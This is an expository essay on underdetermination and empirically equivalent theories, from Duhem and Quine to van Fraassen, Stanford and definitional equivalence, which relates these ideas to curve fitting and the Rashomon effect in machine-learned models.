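# Underdetermination, Empirically Equivalent Theories and the Rashomon Effect in Fitted Models

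## How evidence can leave the choice of theory open

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence does not settle which of several theories to believe. Philosophers of science have discussed it since the early twentieth century, mostly with examples from physics. Statisticians face a closely related problem, because many different models may fit a single dataset almost equally well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If the shopper bought at least one of each, four baskets are possible: one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, three oranges and four apples, or four oranges and two apples. A shopper who bought only one kind of fruit could have bought ten apples or five oranges. The total rules out six oranges, which would cost $12,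 and any odd number of apples, because the oranges always cost an even number of dollars. But the total isn't enough to determine which of the possible baskets the shopper bought.

*Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter of a book that extends the idea to ethics, sets out three conditions for cases of underdetermination. First, knowing all the evidence is not enough to know which theory is right. Second, knowing the right theory is enough to work out the evidence, just as someone who knows what is in a shopping basket can work out the bill, but not the reverse. Third, the theories must conflict, so that at most one of them is true. The same temperature predictions given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit differ in almost every number but do not conflict. This third condition is the hardest to check, because an apparent disagreement may disappear when one theory is translated into the terms of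 the other.

### When a prediction fails

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a 1906 book, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction from it, they also need assumptions about other laws, the surroundings and how their instruments work. Gillies (1995) sets out the logic in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, using Newton's mechanics as the example. Let T be the three laws of motion together with the law of gravity. Let A be the auxiliary assumptions an astronomer needs to apply T to the solar system, such as that no forces except gravity act on the planets. Let O be the predicted observation.

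If T and A, then O.
But not O.
Therefore, not both T and A.

We can deduce that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this *holist underdetermination*.

Duhem's best-known example is Léon Foucault's 1850 experiment on light. Physicists disagreed about whether light consists of particles or waves. On Newton's version of the particle theory, the refractive index between two media equals the speed of light in the second divided by its speed in the first. This index is greater than one for light passing from air into water, so light should travel faster in water. The wave theory predicted that it would travel more slowly, and Foucault found that it did.

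Foucault's contemporary François Arago considered the matter closed, but Duhem did not. He argued that the measurement refuted Newton's system of optics as a whole, and that the fault might lie in the system's assumptions about the forces that a transparent medium exerts on the particles. If physicists had cared enough about the particle hypothesis, they could have built a new optics on it that agreed with Foucault's measurement. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to locate an ailment from disorders of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel.

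Duhem thought scientists could have good reason to abandon a theory even when logic did not compel them to. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had stubbornly defended the particle theory, gave it up after the experiment, and Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of "good sense". Cassini (2015) rejects Duhem's reading of the episode and argues that crucial experiments exist, because one can describe their results in terms neutral between the competing theories. Yet he grants that evidence may confirm one theory and disconfirm its rivals without giving sufficient reason to accept or reject any of them, so his position is closer to Duhem's than the dispute suggests.

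Two episodes in astronomy show that the difficulty arises in practice. In the 1840s Uranus was not following the orbit calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. Leverrier then tried the same remedy on Mercury, whose closest point to the sun was advancing slightly too fast, by about 41 seconds of arc per century according to an 1898 measurement. He postulated a planet called Vulcan inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915, gives an extra advance of about 43 seconds, within the margin of error. The two anomalies had looked much alike, but the first came from a mistaken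 auxiliary assumption and the second from a mistake in the main theory.

Gillies thinks Duhem's claim is too broad even for physics. Under Kepler's first law, planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and a long enough series of observed positions that fit no such ellipse would refute the law directly. This objection is reasonable but limited, because an astronomer who measures a position with a telescope relies on optics, and Duhem held that nobody can interpret an instrument without theory.

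The philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the point from physics to everything people believe. He pictured knowledge as a man-made fabric that touches experience only along its edges, which later writers call the *web of belief*. The belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street is near the edge, while theoretical physics and logic are further in. Someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses has to change something, but she can choose what to change. She can give up the belief about the houses, decide that she is on the wrong street, or, in the extreme case, put the experience down to hallucination. Quine concluded that a person can hold any statement true "come what may" by making drastic enough adjustments elsewhere, and that no statement is immune to revision, including the laws of logic. In practice, people prefer small changes and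 simple systems.

Laudan objects in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that such arguments treat whatever is logically possible as if it were reasonable. One could blame every unwelcome observation on a hallucination, but nobody has shown that this would be sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry argues that the objection is incomplete, because Quine counts the rules of good reasoning to which Laudan appeals as further beliefs in the web, open to revision like the rest. This reply protects Quine from a quick dismissal, but it doesn't show that all revisions are equally good, and Quine never thought they were.

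### When several theories fit

*Contrastive underdetermination* is the possibility that a body of evidence supports more than one theory. Unlike holist underdetermination, it doesn't start from a failed prediction. If children who play violent video games are more aggressive in the playground, the games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or bullying may cause both. The correlation alone fits all three accounts.

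Duhem also argued that even if Foucault had refuted the particle hypothesis in isolation, he would not have proved that light is a wave. In geometry, refuting one of two contradictory theorems proves the other, but the particle and wave hypotheses could both be false, because light may be something nobody has yet imagined. In the twentieth century, physicists did adopt a different account, on which light has both wave and particle aspects.

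Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. A scientist who knew which assumption to blame for a failed prediction would still not know whether other theories fit the evidence equally well. Knowing that only one theory fit the evidence would not tell her which assumption to blame if that theory's next prediction failed. *Underdetermination in Science* instead treats holism as one way philosophers argue for underdetermination, since different revisions to a theory after a failed prediction can lead to incompatible theories. That is a reasonable way to organize the philosophical debate, but several models can fit the same data without any prediction having failed. "Underdetermination" without qualification will therefore mean the contrastive kind.

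*Transient underdetermination*, a label from the philosopher Larry Sklar, is underdetermination by the evidence now in hand that later evidence could end. A receipt would end it for the shopper. In medicine, before scientists discovered the bacterium that causes cholera, doctors could not tell from the data whether the cause was contagion, inheritance or the inhalation of decomposing matter. Underdetermination is *permanent* if no future evidence would end it. The usual argument for permanent cases rests on *empirical equivalence*, which means that two theories make the same predictions about everything observable. The philosopher Kyle Stanford takes a position in between. He accepts that most individual cases are transient but thinks that new ones keep replacing them, so that scientists always face at least one.

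The phrase "fits the evidence equally well" is also ambiguous, because two theories can entail the same data and still differ in how well the data support them. Some creationists hold that God made the earth about six thousand years ago, with fossils that misleadingly look much older. This account can be stated so that it implies every observation that standard geology implies, including all future ones. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the fossils support the two accounts equally.

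### Models, loss and fit

Curves drawn through points are the standard illustration of contrastive underdetermination, and they supply the statistical vocabulary too. Suppose an experimenter has three measurements: at x = 0 she reads y = 0, at x = 1 she reads y = 1, and at x = 2 she reads y = 2. A *model* here is a definite rule f that turns an input x into a predicted output f(x). The *hypothesis class* is the set of models among which a fitting procedure may choose, for instance all straight lines. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model fits the data, so that lower is better. A common choice is the average squared error over the n measurements:

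L(f) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

*Fitting* a model means searching the hypothesis class for a member with the lowest loss, or as close to the lowest as the procedure can get.

The line f(x) = x goes through all three points. Its loss is zero, and no other straight line does as well. If the experimenter widens the class to include cubic curves, the line loses its special position. Every curve of the form

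f(x) = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

has zero loss too, whatever the number c, because the added term vanishes at 0, 1 and 2. For different values of c these curves agree on the three measurements and nowhere else. At x = 3 the straight line gives 3, the curve with c = 1 gives 9, and the curve with c = −1 gives −3. A fourth measurement at x = 3 would leave at most one of them standing. But the experimenter could then widen the class again, multiply the added term by (x − 3), and have a fresh infinity of curves through all four points. The same construction works for any finite number of points.

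How much the data leave open therefore depends on the hypothesis class. Only one straight line passes through three collinear points, but infinitely many cubics do, and the variety is far larger if the class contains every function. The underdetermination between any two particular curves is transient, because another measurement where they differ would separate them, but no finite number of measurements can single out one curve from the class of all functions.

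Actual measurements contain error, so perfect fit is seldom the aim. If the three readings had been 0.1, 0.9 and 2.1, the line f(x) = x would have a loss of 0.01, and the best straight line, slightly above it, would have a loss of about 0.009. This difference gives little reason to prefer one to the other. These two lines are nearly the same, but in richer classes, models with almost equal losses can work quite differently inside. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*. The *Rashomon set* is the set of models whose loss is within a stated tolerance of the lowest loss.

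The curves do not directly show that evidence never favors one scientific theory over its rivals, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, scientists who test fundamental hypotheses are rarely looking for curves through points. The curves above all relate the same two quantities, x and y, whereas the particle and wave theories differed over what light is. Each theory also had to cohere with the rest of physics, and a table of three readings imposes no similar constraint. The proof also counts every function as a rival, including countless ones that nobody would have a reason to propose.

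Machine learning is much closer to curve fitting. A neural network is itself a function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers to lower a loss on a finite dataset. If the class of networks is rich enough, the point about curves applies literally, and different networks can fit the data equally well. That doesn't settle how much these networks differ internally, or whether any training procedure in use would find them.

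### Different concepts for the same data

A *carving* is a way of dividing a subject matter into kinds, variables or concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of the word "planet", which included the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's system, and the earth but not the sun in Copernicus's.

Two conceptual schemes are *incommensurable* if they share no language in which their claims could be fully compared. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend popularized the term in philosophy of science in 1962. Kuhn insisted that scientists can still compare incommensurable theories, even though they cannot translate certain groups of interlocking terms from one theory into the other.

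*Convergent realism* is the view that successful inquirers approach the same true description of the world. Laudan attacks the view in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, where he formulates it as a claim about successive theories. In this version, the theories of mature sciences are typically approximately true, and later ones are closer to the truth than earlier ones. Kuhn also rejected the view, comparing scientific change to evolution, which does not move toward a fixed goal.

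Suppose that a trained network predicts a dataset as well as a scientist's theory does, but the quantities inside the network match none of the scientist's concepts. The network may have found a different way of dividing the world into concepts, one as good as the scientist's or better. The two schemes may be incommensurable. The difference may also have a more ordinary cause, such as too little data, an accidental regularity that the network exploits, or a scientist's misreading of what the network computes. A convergent realist would expect the difference to shrink as the network and the theory improve, whereas someone who thinks that the world can be divided equally well in many ways would see no reason to expect this. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by training many networks on the same data and comparing the quantities inside them.

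## Empirically equivalent theories and the case for withholding belief

Some philosophers have used empirical equivalence to argue that nobody should believe what scientific theories claim about things no one can observe. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every theory has rivals that make the same predictions about everything observable.
2. Any possible evidence supports such rivals equally well.
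3. Therefore, no evidence can justify believing one of them rather than the others.

If this is right, a chemist can rely on atomic theory to predict what will happen in a test tube, but no experiment can give her a reason to believe in atoms. The argument is against *scientific realism*, which Belot (2022), in *Gravity and Grace*, defines partly as the view that a theory's empirical success gives us some reason to think it true. In *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, Acuña replaces premise 2 with the blunter claim that a theory can be confirmed only by entailing the evidence. Anyone who accepts this claim will find premise 2 obvious.

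### Newton's universe at rest and in motion

The standard example comes from Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton thought that bodies move through absolute space, a background whose places stay fixed over time, and that the solar system's center of gravity is at rest in it. Let T(v) be Newton's laws of motion and gravity together with the claim that this center of gravity moves through absolute space at a constant velocity v. Newton's own theory is then T(0).

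No observation of how bodies move could distinguish T(0) from T(v). Suppose we add the same velocity to every body in the universe, so that a body at position x(t) is now at x(t) + vt. Newton's second law is

F = m · d²x/dt²

and the second derivative of vt is zero, so every acceleration stays the same. The distance between any two bodies stays the same too, because vt cancels when we subtract one position from the other. Gravity depends only on masses and distances, so the forces don't change either. Eclipses happen on the same dates whatever the value of v. There are infinitely many possible values, and at most one of the resulting theories is true.

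Acuña replies that the example reveals a flaw in Newton's theory rather than a choice between theories. Absolute velocity plays no part in deriving any prediction, which strongly suggests that it corresponds to nothing physical. Absolute acceleration is different, because it has visible effects. When a bucket of water spins, the water climbs the sides, and Newton took this as evidence for absolute space. But in the early twentieth century, physicists and mathematicians developed neo-Newtonian spacetime, which keeps absolute acceleration without absolute velocity. In this structure it makes no sense to ask whether a place now is the same place as one an hour ago, so a body has a velocity only relative to other bodies or frames of reference. Newton's theory then makes the same predictions without any v to disagree about. Acuña points out that physicists never debated the correct value of v,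 although Leibniz did dispute whether the notion meant anything.

### Recipes for making rivals

Even a better example would concern only one theory, and premise 1 is about all of them. Kukla (1996), in *Does every theory have empirically equivalent rivals?*, proposed general recipes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three rivals that one can supposedly construct for any theory T:

- T's observable consequences are all true, but T itself is false.
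- The world behaves as T describes whenever someone observes it, and in some specific, incompatible way when no one does.
- Powerful beings manipulate our experience so that T appears to be true.

Johannesson (2022) shows in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* that denying a theory T while keeping its observable consequences doesn't always produce an equivalent rival. Suppose T leaves open whether any comet is green, but includes the claim that if one is, a certain kind of invisible particle exists. If T's observable consequences are all true, T can be false only if there is a green comet and no such particle. The supposed rival therefore predicts a green comet, which T does not. This exception is narrow, because the method does work for a theory that asserts outright that something unobservable exists, as most theories in physics do.

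Kyle Stanford makes the more serious objection that Kukla's recipes have nothing in particular to do with science. The manipulating beings are a version of the evil demon that Descartes imagined in order to doubt everything he could. Any reason they give us to doubt atomic theory is an equally good reason to doubt that there is a table in the room, so someone who is untroubled by general skepticism has no new reason to worry about atoms.

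Van Fraassen's method does not lead to general skepticism, because it starts from one particular theory and adds a claim for which, according to that theory itself, we can never have evidence. Stanford's answer is to leave that claim out. A Newtonian in 1700 could have declined to say how fast the solar system moves through absolute space without losing any predictions. Even if she had believed T(0) when some other T(v) was true, nearly everything else she believed about forces and orbits would have been unaffected.

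Stanford concluded in 2001 and 2006 that nobody had made a convincing general case for premise 1. Johannesson's result changes this somewhat. In 1975 Quine left open whether every theory has an empirically equivalent but incompatible rival that is more than a rewording of it. Johannesson proves that this is true of every consistent theory that posits infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list. The proof treats a theory as a set of sentences in a simple formal language, with a vocabulary divided into empirical and theoretical terms. It shows that a rival exists, but not that the rival explains anything or that anyone would find it credible. So premise 1 may well be true of many theories, but in such a weak sense that the argument depends mostly on premise 2.

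In *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, Worrall (2011) argues that if two theories are equivalent in the sense that they share every consequence expressible in purely observational vocabulary, they must also agree on many clearly theoretical claims. One such claim is "some things are not observable", which contains no theoretical terms but could not be checked by looking. Van Fraassen used this example to criticize this definition of equivalence. Worrall therefore doubts that a proof of premise 1 would do much damage to realism.

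### Rivals from physics

Some empirically equivalent theories in geometry are neither skeptical fantasies nor idle additions to an existing theory. Acuña discusses a parable by the mathematician Henri Poincaré about two-dimensional physicists who live on a flat disk that is hot at the center and at absolute zero at the edge. Everything on the disk, including the physicists and their measuring rods, shrinks as it cools. A physicist who walks toward the edge takes ever smaller steps and never arrives, so she concludes that her world is infinite. When she measures circles, the circumference is always more than 2π times the radius, as on some curved surfaces. A colleague suggests that the world is a flat, finite disk on which all rods shrink. Their measurements fit both accounts.

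Acuña thinks the parable poses little threat, because Poincaré invented a world to suit both theories. But Hans Reichenbach extended the idea to actual physics. He argued that whatever geometry our instruments indicate, we can assume a different one if we also assume a "universal force" that distorts all instruments alike.

Gravity resembles such a force, because it accelerates all bodies equally. If a planet of mass m orbits a star of mass M at distance r, the force on it is GMm/r², where G is a constant. Dividing by m gives its acceleration, GM/r². The planet's mass cancels out, so its path depends on its starting position and velocity, not on what it is made of. We can therefore treat the path as a feature of spacetime itself. In this version of Newton's theory, there is no gravitational force, and a planet follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime. The philosopher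 John Earman (1993) presents the two versions as serious rivals that make the same predictions. A critic could answer that they are one theory in two notations, which Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) call the "identical rivals response". Whether this is correct depends on what it takes for two theories to be the same.

Earman's other case is harder to explain away. General relativity permits universes that differ in their *topology*, the overall way space connects up with itself. An ant on a vast cylinder sees the same flat surface around it as an ant on an endless sheet. It could discover the difference by walking all the way around, but if the cylinder grew fast enough, the ant would never get back to where it started. Earman argues that even an observer who lived forever might never receive a signal revealing which kind of universe she was in.

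Belot argues that our own universe is probably like this. It began so hot and dense that light could not pass through it, and it is heading for permanent exponential expansion. Signals from regions far enough away will therefore never reach us. Under reasonable assumptions, an immortal observer who could measure everything within her reach, but only to finite precision, could not work out the topology of space. The rival answers differ in more than notation, since a space that closes on itself is different from one that does not.

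Belot also distinguishes two strengths of underdetermination. In the *regular-strength* kind, any finite dataset leaves several hypotheses open, but some method is guaranteed, at least with probability one, to approach the truth as the data accumulate. In the *extra-strength* kind, no method has such a guarantee. Someone who keeps tossing a coin can estimate its bias more and more accurately, but can't learn from the tosses which country minted it. Fitting a continuous curve is a regular-strength problem if the measurements eventually fall arbitrarily close to every point on the line. If measurements are possible only where x is positive, the shape of the curve where x is negative is an extra-strength problem, as is cosmic topology.

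Earman thinks that a few concrete examples of empirically equivalent theories are enough to suggest that only a lack of imagination keeps us from finding others everywhere, though he concedes that he has not shown how far the problem extends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of science disagree. They note that the convincing examples all come from one highly mathematical area of physics, where it is unclear what a serious alternative has to look like. Philip Kitcher (1993) asks skeptics to produce a rival explanation before expecting anyone to give up a theory. This seems fair as a rule for particular cases. It gives us a reason to suspend judgment about the topology of space, since physicists can write down the alternatives, but not yet about the bacterium that causes cholera.

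### Whether equivalence lasts

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attack both premises in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991; reprinted in Balashov and Rosenberg's anthology *Philosophy of Science*, 2002). They first reject the idea that philosophers can establish once and for all that two theories are empirically equivalent. That would require a complete list of each theory's observable consequences, and they give two reasons why no such list stays complete.

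New instruments change what counts as observable. The sun's interior is opaque to light, for example, but as Belot notes, neutrinos pass through it, and physicists could in principle use them to form an image of it. An astronomer with a good enough neutrino detector could then distinguish between two theories that differed only about the sun's interior, even though they might have seemed equivalent to an astronomer with a telescope.

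The other reason is that scientists need auxiliary assumptions to derive predictions, as Duhem pointed out, and these assumptions change. Laudan and Leplin distinguish the observations a theory implies by itself from the much larger class it implies with the help of auxiliaries. Scientists mostly test theories by the predictions that need auxiliaries, so a theory gains testable consequences when they accept a new auxiliary and loses some when they reject an old one. A finding that two theories are empirically equivalent therefore holds only relative to the science of the day.

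An example from geophysics shows that the possibilities we can rule out depend on the kind of evidence we have. Newton found that a uniform ball and a hollow shell of the same mass produce the same gravity outside themselves. Belot cites a more general result that George Stokes obtained in 1867. For any region inside the earth, some arrangement of mass leaves that region empty and still fits every measurement of gravity made from outside. If gravity were our only evidence, nobody could ever rule out a large cavity under Paris, but geologists can also learn about the interior from earthquake waves.

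Laudan and Leplin even apply their point to Newton's moving universes. They imagine physicists coming to believe in a particle, the "bason", whose creation requires energy from the universe's absolute motion. Basons would then appear under certain laboratory conditions if the universe is moving through absolute space, but not if it is at rest. The example is contrived because it gives absolute velocity a physical role it has never had. Still, it supports the modest claim that nobody can prove from Newton's mechanics alone that T(0) and T(v) will remain equivalent whatever physicists discover.

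These arguments do not show that evidence will eventually distinguish between all empirically equivalent theories. Sometimes our best physics implies that we will never obtain certain evidence, as with regions of the universe whose light cannot reach us. Belot also mentions newly formed neutron stars, which are so hot that even neutrinos cannot escape freely, and whose internal structure may be impossible to determine from outside. Anyone who expects to get around such limits is expecting the physics that implies them to be wrong.

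The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to Laudan and Leplin. One is that equivalence holds between total systems of belief, each of which already includes all its auxiliary assumptions. Two such systems might agree about every possible observation while containing different theories of light. This avoids the problem of changing auxiliaries, but convincing examples of equivalent total systems are much harder to find than examples of equivalent theories, and a quick construction like van Fraassen's does little to help.

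Alternatively, they can concede that equivalences change over time, and claim only that a theory always has some equivalent rival, though not always the same one. This reply is logically sound, but it assumes a steady supply of rivals. The Newtonian example shows that rivals with idle additions are easy to produce, but a scientist can dismiss them by leaving the addition out.

Leplin later argued that scientists can confirm auxiliary assumptions independently and so judge how well a theory is doing. Sarkar (2000), in another paper called *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination*, objects that Leplin inconsistently wants to admit only auxiliaries that fit with already confirmed theories. If that is right, a defender of a rival total system could complain that the test favored the established theories from the start.

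### Whether equivalent theories have equal support

Laudan and Leplin also argue that premise 2 would be false even if some theories remained empirically equivalent forever. In their view, a theory can have consequences that are not evidence for it, and it can be supported by evidence that is not among its consequences.

Some consequences of a theory are not evidence for it. Laudan and Leplin imagine a television preacher who claims that regular reading of scripture brings on puberty in boys. He cites a study in which 1,000 boys had to read scripture from the age of seven and all had reached puberty by sixteen. His hypothesis implies this result, but the result does not support it, because the boys would have reached puberty anyway.

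Conversely, some evidence for a theory is not among its consequences. If we suspect that a coin is biased, learning that a habitual drunk made the die from which it was cast supports our suspicion, although the hypothesis of bias implies nothing about who made the die. Singh (2022) gives a scientific example in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, a set of seminar slides on the paper. The theory of continental drift implies that the climate of each region used to be different, and that old iron-bearing rocks in a region are magnetized in a different direction from newer ones. Magnetic measurements support the theory of drift and thereby the hypothesis about climate, even though that hypothesis by itself implies nothing about magnetism. Suppose a second hypothesis made all the same predictions about climate but did not follow from continental drift. The magnetic measurements would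 support the first climate hypothesis but not the second.

Evidence for one consequence of a general theory supports its other consequences only if the theory connects them. The statement "Iron rusts and there is life on Mars" implies both claims but does not connect them, so rust is not evidence of life on Mars. Continental drift does connect its consequences, because the same movement that carried a region into a new climate also changed its position relative to the magnetic pole.

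The move to total systems also weakens this argument. If the theories we compare already contain everything anyone believes, no wider theory is left to support one but not the other. Defenders of premise 2 would still have to explain why theories that imply the same evidence are equally supported by it. Few people would accept that a young earth with misleading fossils is as well supported as an old earth.

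Probability theory helps to show what is at stake. Earman complains that Laudan and Leplin never say which methods of inductive reasoning they have in mind. He favors Bayesianism, on which people assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as evidence comes in. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence e, Bayes's theorem gives

P(H₁|e) / P(H₂|e) = [P(e|H₁) / P(e|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

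The left side is the ratio of H₁'s probability to H₂'s after we learn e, and the last factor is the same ratio before. If both hypotheses give e the same probability, the middle factor is 1 and learning e doesn't change the ratio. When this holds for all possible evidence, a person who starts out thinking H₁ a thousand times more probable than H₂ will always think so.

So if two theories are perfectly equivalent, evidence cannot change how we rank them, but it doesn't follow that we should find them equally believable. The argument for withholding belief then depends on whether the initial ranking was reasonable. Skeptics will say that it reflects taste, while their opponents may appeal to considerations such as simplicity. The formula also lets us restate Laudan and Leplin's point about evidence from outside. Two hypotheses can imply the same observations and still, given what else we know,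 assign different probabilities to an observation that neither implies, in which case the middle factor is not 1.

Earman thinks that underdetermination poses a real problem for Bayesians. He argues that their methods are less reliable in the long run for hypotheses about unobservable things than for predictions about observable things we have not yet observed. If so, unobservables raise a problem beyond the ordinary worry that the future may not resemble the past. Douven and Horsten (1998), in *Earman on Underdetermination and Empirical Indistinguishability*, report that he uses some of these results to defend a version of anti-realism.

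### What van Fraassen recommends

Readers often take van Fraassen to be using the argument from empirical equivalents to support his own view, *constructive empiricism*, which holds that the aim of science is to find *empirically adequate* theories. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. A scientist who accepts a theory need believe only that it is empirically adequate. She can understand its claims about electrons literally and use them in her work while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist.

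The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this common reading and says van Fraassen doesn't hold that equivalent rivals force us to lower our ambitions. The Newtonian universes illustrate the difference between truth and empirical adequacy. If T(0) is empirically adequate, so is every T(v), and someone who believes only that these theories are empirically adequate never has to choose among them. Van Fraassen stops there because he thinks we should believe only as much as we need to take full advantage of our theories. Showing that premise 1 or 2 is false would therefore not refute constructive empiricism.

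His critics reply that the same caution would lead us to doubt empirical adequacy too. An empirically adequate theory has to be right about all future observations as well as past ones, and rivals could fit everything observed so far but disagree about future observations. Van Fraassen grants that believing a theory is empirically adequate is risky, but he says that believing it is true is riskier. He says no principle of reasoning requires us to take the second risk because we have taken the first, as if we "might as well hang for a sheep as a lamb".

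Laudan and Leplin argue that a theory stripped of its claims about unobservable things is not a rival to the full theory, because it follows from the full theory, so everyone who believes that theory already accepts it. Similarly, constructive empiricists ask realists to justify believing something more, whereas those who argue from empirical equivalents ask them to justify believing one thing instead of another. Most philosophers of science answer van Fraassen that we are entitled to believe as much as the evidence supports, even if we don't need to believe that much. Settling that disagreement would require explaining what entitles someone to a belief, and finding more equivalent theories wouldn't help.

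### Theories nobody has thought of yet

Kyle Stanford's own argument for underdetermination does not rely on empirical equivalence. He starts from transient underdetermination, which is not very worrying if it happens once. But suppose that whenever scientists decide whether to believe a theory, the evidence probably supports at least one very different theory just as well. They would then face the problem every time, even if they eventually resolved each case.

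Stanford accepts that our current theories have much better support than any alternatives scientists have come up with. He worries about *unconceived alternatives*, the theories that nobody has thought of. John Stuart Mill raised a similar worry in *A System of Logic*, where he wrote that there are probably a thousand more possible hypotheses which, "for want of anything analogous in our experience, our minds are unfitted to conceive".

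Stanford's evidence comes from the history of science. Aristotle's account of motion gave way to Descartes's, Descartes's to Newton's, and Newton's to the theories of modern physics. In each case, he argues, the evidence available when the earlier theory was dominant also strongly supported the later theory, which no one had yet imagined. Much of his work consists of case studies meant to show that scientists had failed to conceive of the alternatives, rather than considered and rejected them. He infers that we are probably in the same position now, which he calls the "New Induction".

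This is a good answer to Kitcher's demand for an actual rival. In 1800, nobody could have named an actual rival to Newton's theory of gravity, yet general relativity also fits the observations astronomers had then. The absence of a known rival partly reflected the limits of their imagination, and it was weaker evidence for Newton's theory than they supposed. However, the New Induction is only as strong as its historical cases, and Stanford admits that these are fallible evidence rather than proof. We also can't infer from it what the missing theories contain, so it gives a scientist no reason to doubt one part of her theory more than another.

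Anjan Chakravartty raises a related objection in *What You Don't Know Can't Hurt You* (2008). He argues that a realist who can explain why past theories failed can deal with unconceived alternatives in the same way. On his account, realists should believe only certain parts of a successful theory. If those parts reappear in the theories that replace it, it matters much less that nobody had thought of the replacements. In a standard example from optics, Augustin-Jean Fresnel derived equations in the early nineteenth century for how much light a surface reflects, assuming that light is a wave in a medium called the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the equations.

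Selective realists still have to say in advance which parts of a theory will last. Most physicists in Fresnel's day thought that a wave must be a wave in something, so they would probably have counted the ether among the safest parts of the theory. If we can recognize the lasting parts only after a new theory arrives, selective realism describes the history of science well, but we can't use it to decide how much of our current theories to believe.

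## When two theories are one theory in different notation

Two theories are *theoretically equivalent* if they make the same claims about the world in different notation. Nobody has to choose between a chemistry textbook and its French translation, because anyone who believes one believes the other. If two empirically equivalent theories are also theoretically equivalent, they have no disagreement for evidence to settle.

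Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, imagined swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout science, so that "Molecules contain atoms" becomes "Electrons contain atoms". Read at face value, the original and altered theories contradict each other in many places. Yet they make the same predictions, and Quine concluded that they are one theory in two wordings.

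*Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals* (Magnus 2003) discusses a similar exchange of "electron" and "proton". Magnus mentions that Paul Horwich views such cases differently and considers the altered theory false, because "electron" already has a meaning and electrons are not in atomic nuclei. On both views, a physicist has nothing to investigate.

Quine generalized from this example. He proposed that two formulations express the same theory if they are empirically equivalent and some systematic replacement of terms turns one into a logical equivalent of the other. A whole phrase can replace a single term. Quine (1992) gives an example from geometry in *Pursuit of Truth*. Straight lines always meet in Riemann's geometry of the sphere, whereas in Euclid's geometry a sphere has no straight lines on it. The conflict disappears if we replace Riemann's "straight line" with "great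 circle", a circle that divides the sphere in half, as the equator does.

In 1975 Quine applied the criterion to a harder case, a version of Poincaré's choice between an infinite space and a finite one in which everything shrinks toward the edge. He thought that suitably replacing terms would turn one theory into the other. Magnus objects that the theory of finite space has a term, "the center of the universe", that applies to exactly one point, while the theory of infinite space treats all points alike and so has no phrase that could pick out the center. By 1992 Quine had also concluded that the two theories differ in more than wording.

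### Definitions in both directions

Barrett and Halvorson show in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence* that Quine's criterion is too permissive even when a replacement exists. One of their examples uses two very small theories. Suppose "charged" and "spinning" stand for properties nobody can observe.

- Theory A: there is exactly one thing, and it is charged and spinning.
- Theory B: there is exactly one thing, and it is charged.

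If we replace "charged" in theory B with "charged and spinning", we get theory A, so Quine's criterion counts them as the same theory. But A implies that the thing is spinning and B does not, so someone could believe B and reject A. Barrett and Halvorson point out that a criterion this permissive makes underdetermination look rarer than it is, because it counts different theories as the same.

Glymour's *Theoretical realism and theoretical equivalence* (1970) proposed a stricter test, *definitional equivalence*. Two theories pass if all the vocabulary of each can be defined in terms of the other's, and if adding these definitions to each theory gives two theories with exactly the same consequences. A definition is allowed only if the theory it is added to implies whatever the definition presupposes. For instance, a name can be defined by a description only if the theory implies that exactly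 one thing fits that description.

Barrett and Halvorson illustrate the test with the theory of groups. A group is a collection with a rule for combining any two members into a third, subject to a few laws. The whole numbers, positive and negative, form a group under addition. One formulation of the theory has a symbol e for the member that changes nothing when combined with others, which is 0 in the case of addition. Another has no such symbol, but has a symbol x⁻¹ for the member that cancels x, which is −x in the case of addition. Each formulation can define the missing symbol:

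x⁻¹ = y if and only if x · y = e and y · x = e

x = e if and only if z · x = z and x · z = z for every z

Once we add these definitions, we can prove the same theorems in both formulations. Theories A and B fail the test, because no definition added to B could settle whether its one thing is spinning.

We can describe almost the same test in terms of translation. Suppose we can translate each theory into the other so that every consequence of the theory we translate from becomes a consequence of the theory we translate into. The theories are *intertranslatable* if translating any sentence there and back gives a sentence that is equivalent, in the original theory, to the one we started with. Barrett and Halvorson prove that definitionally equivalent theories are always intertranslatable, and that the reverse holds if the theories share no vocabulary.

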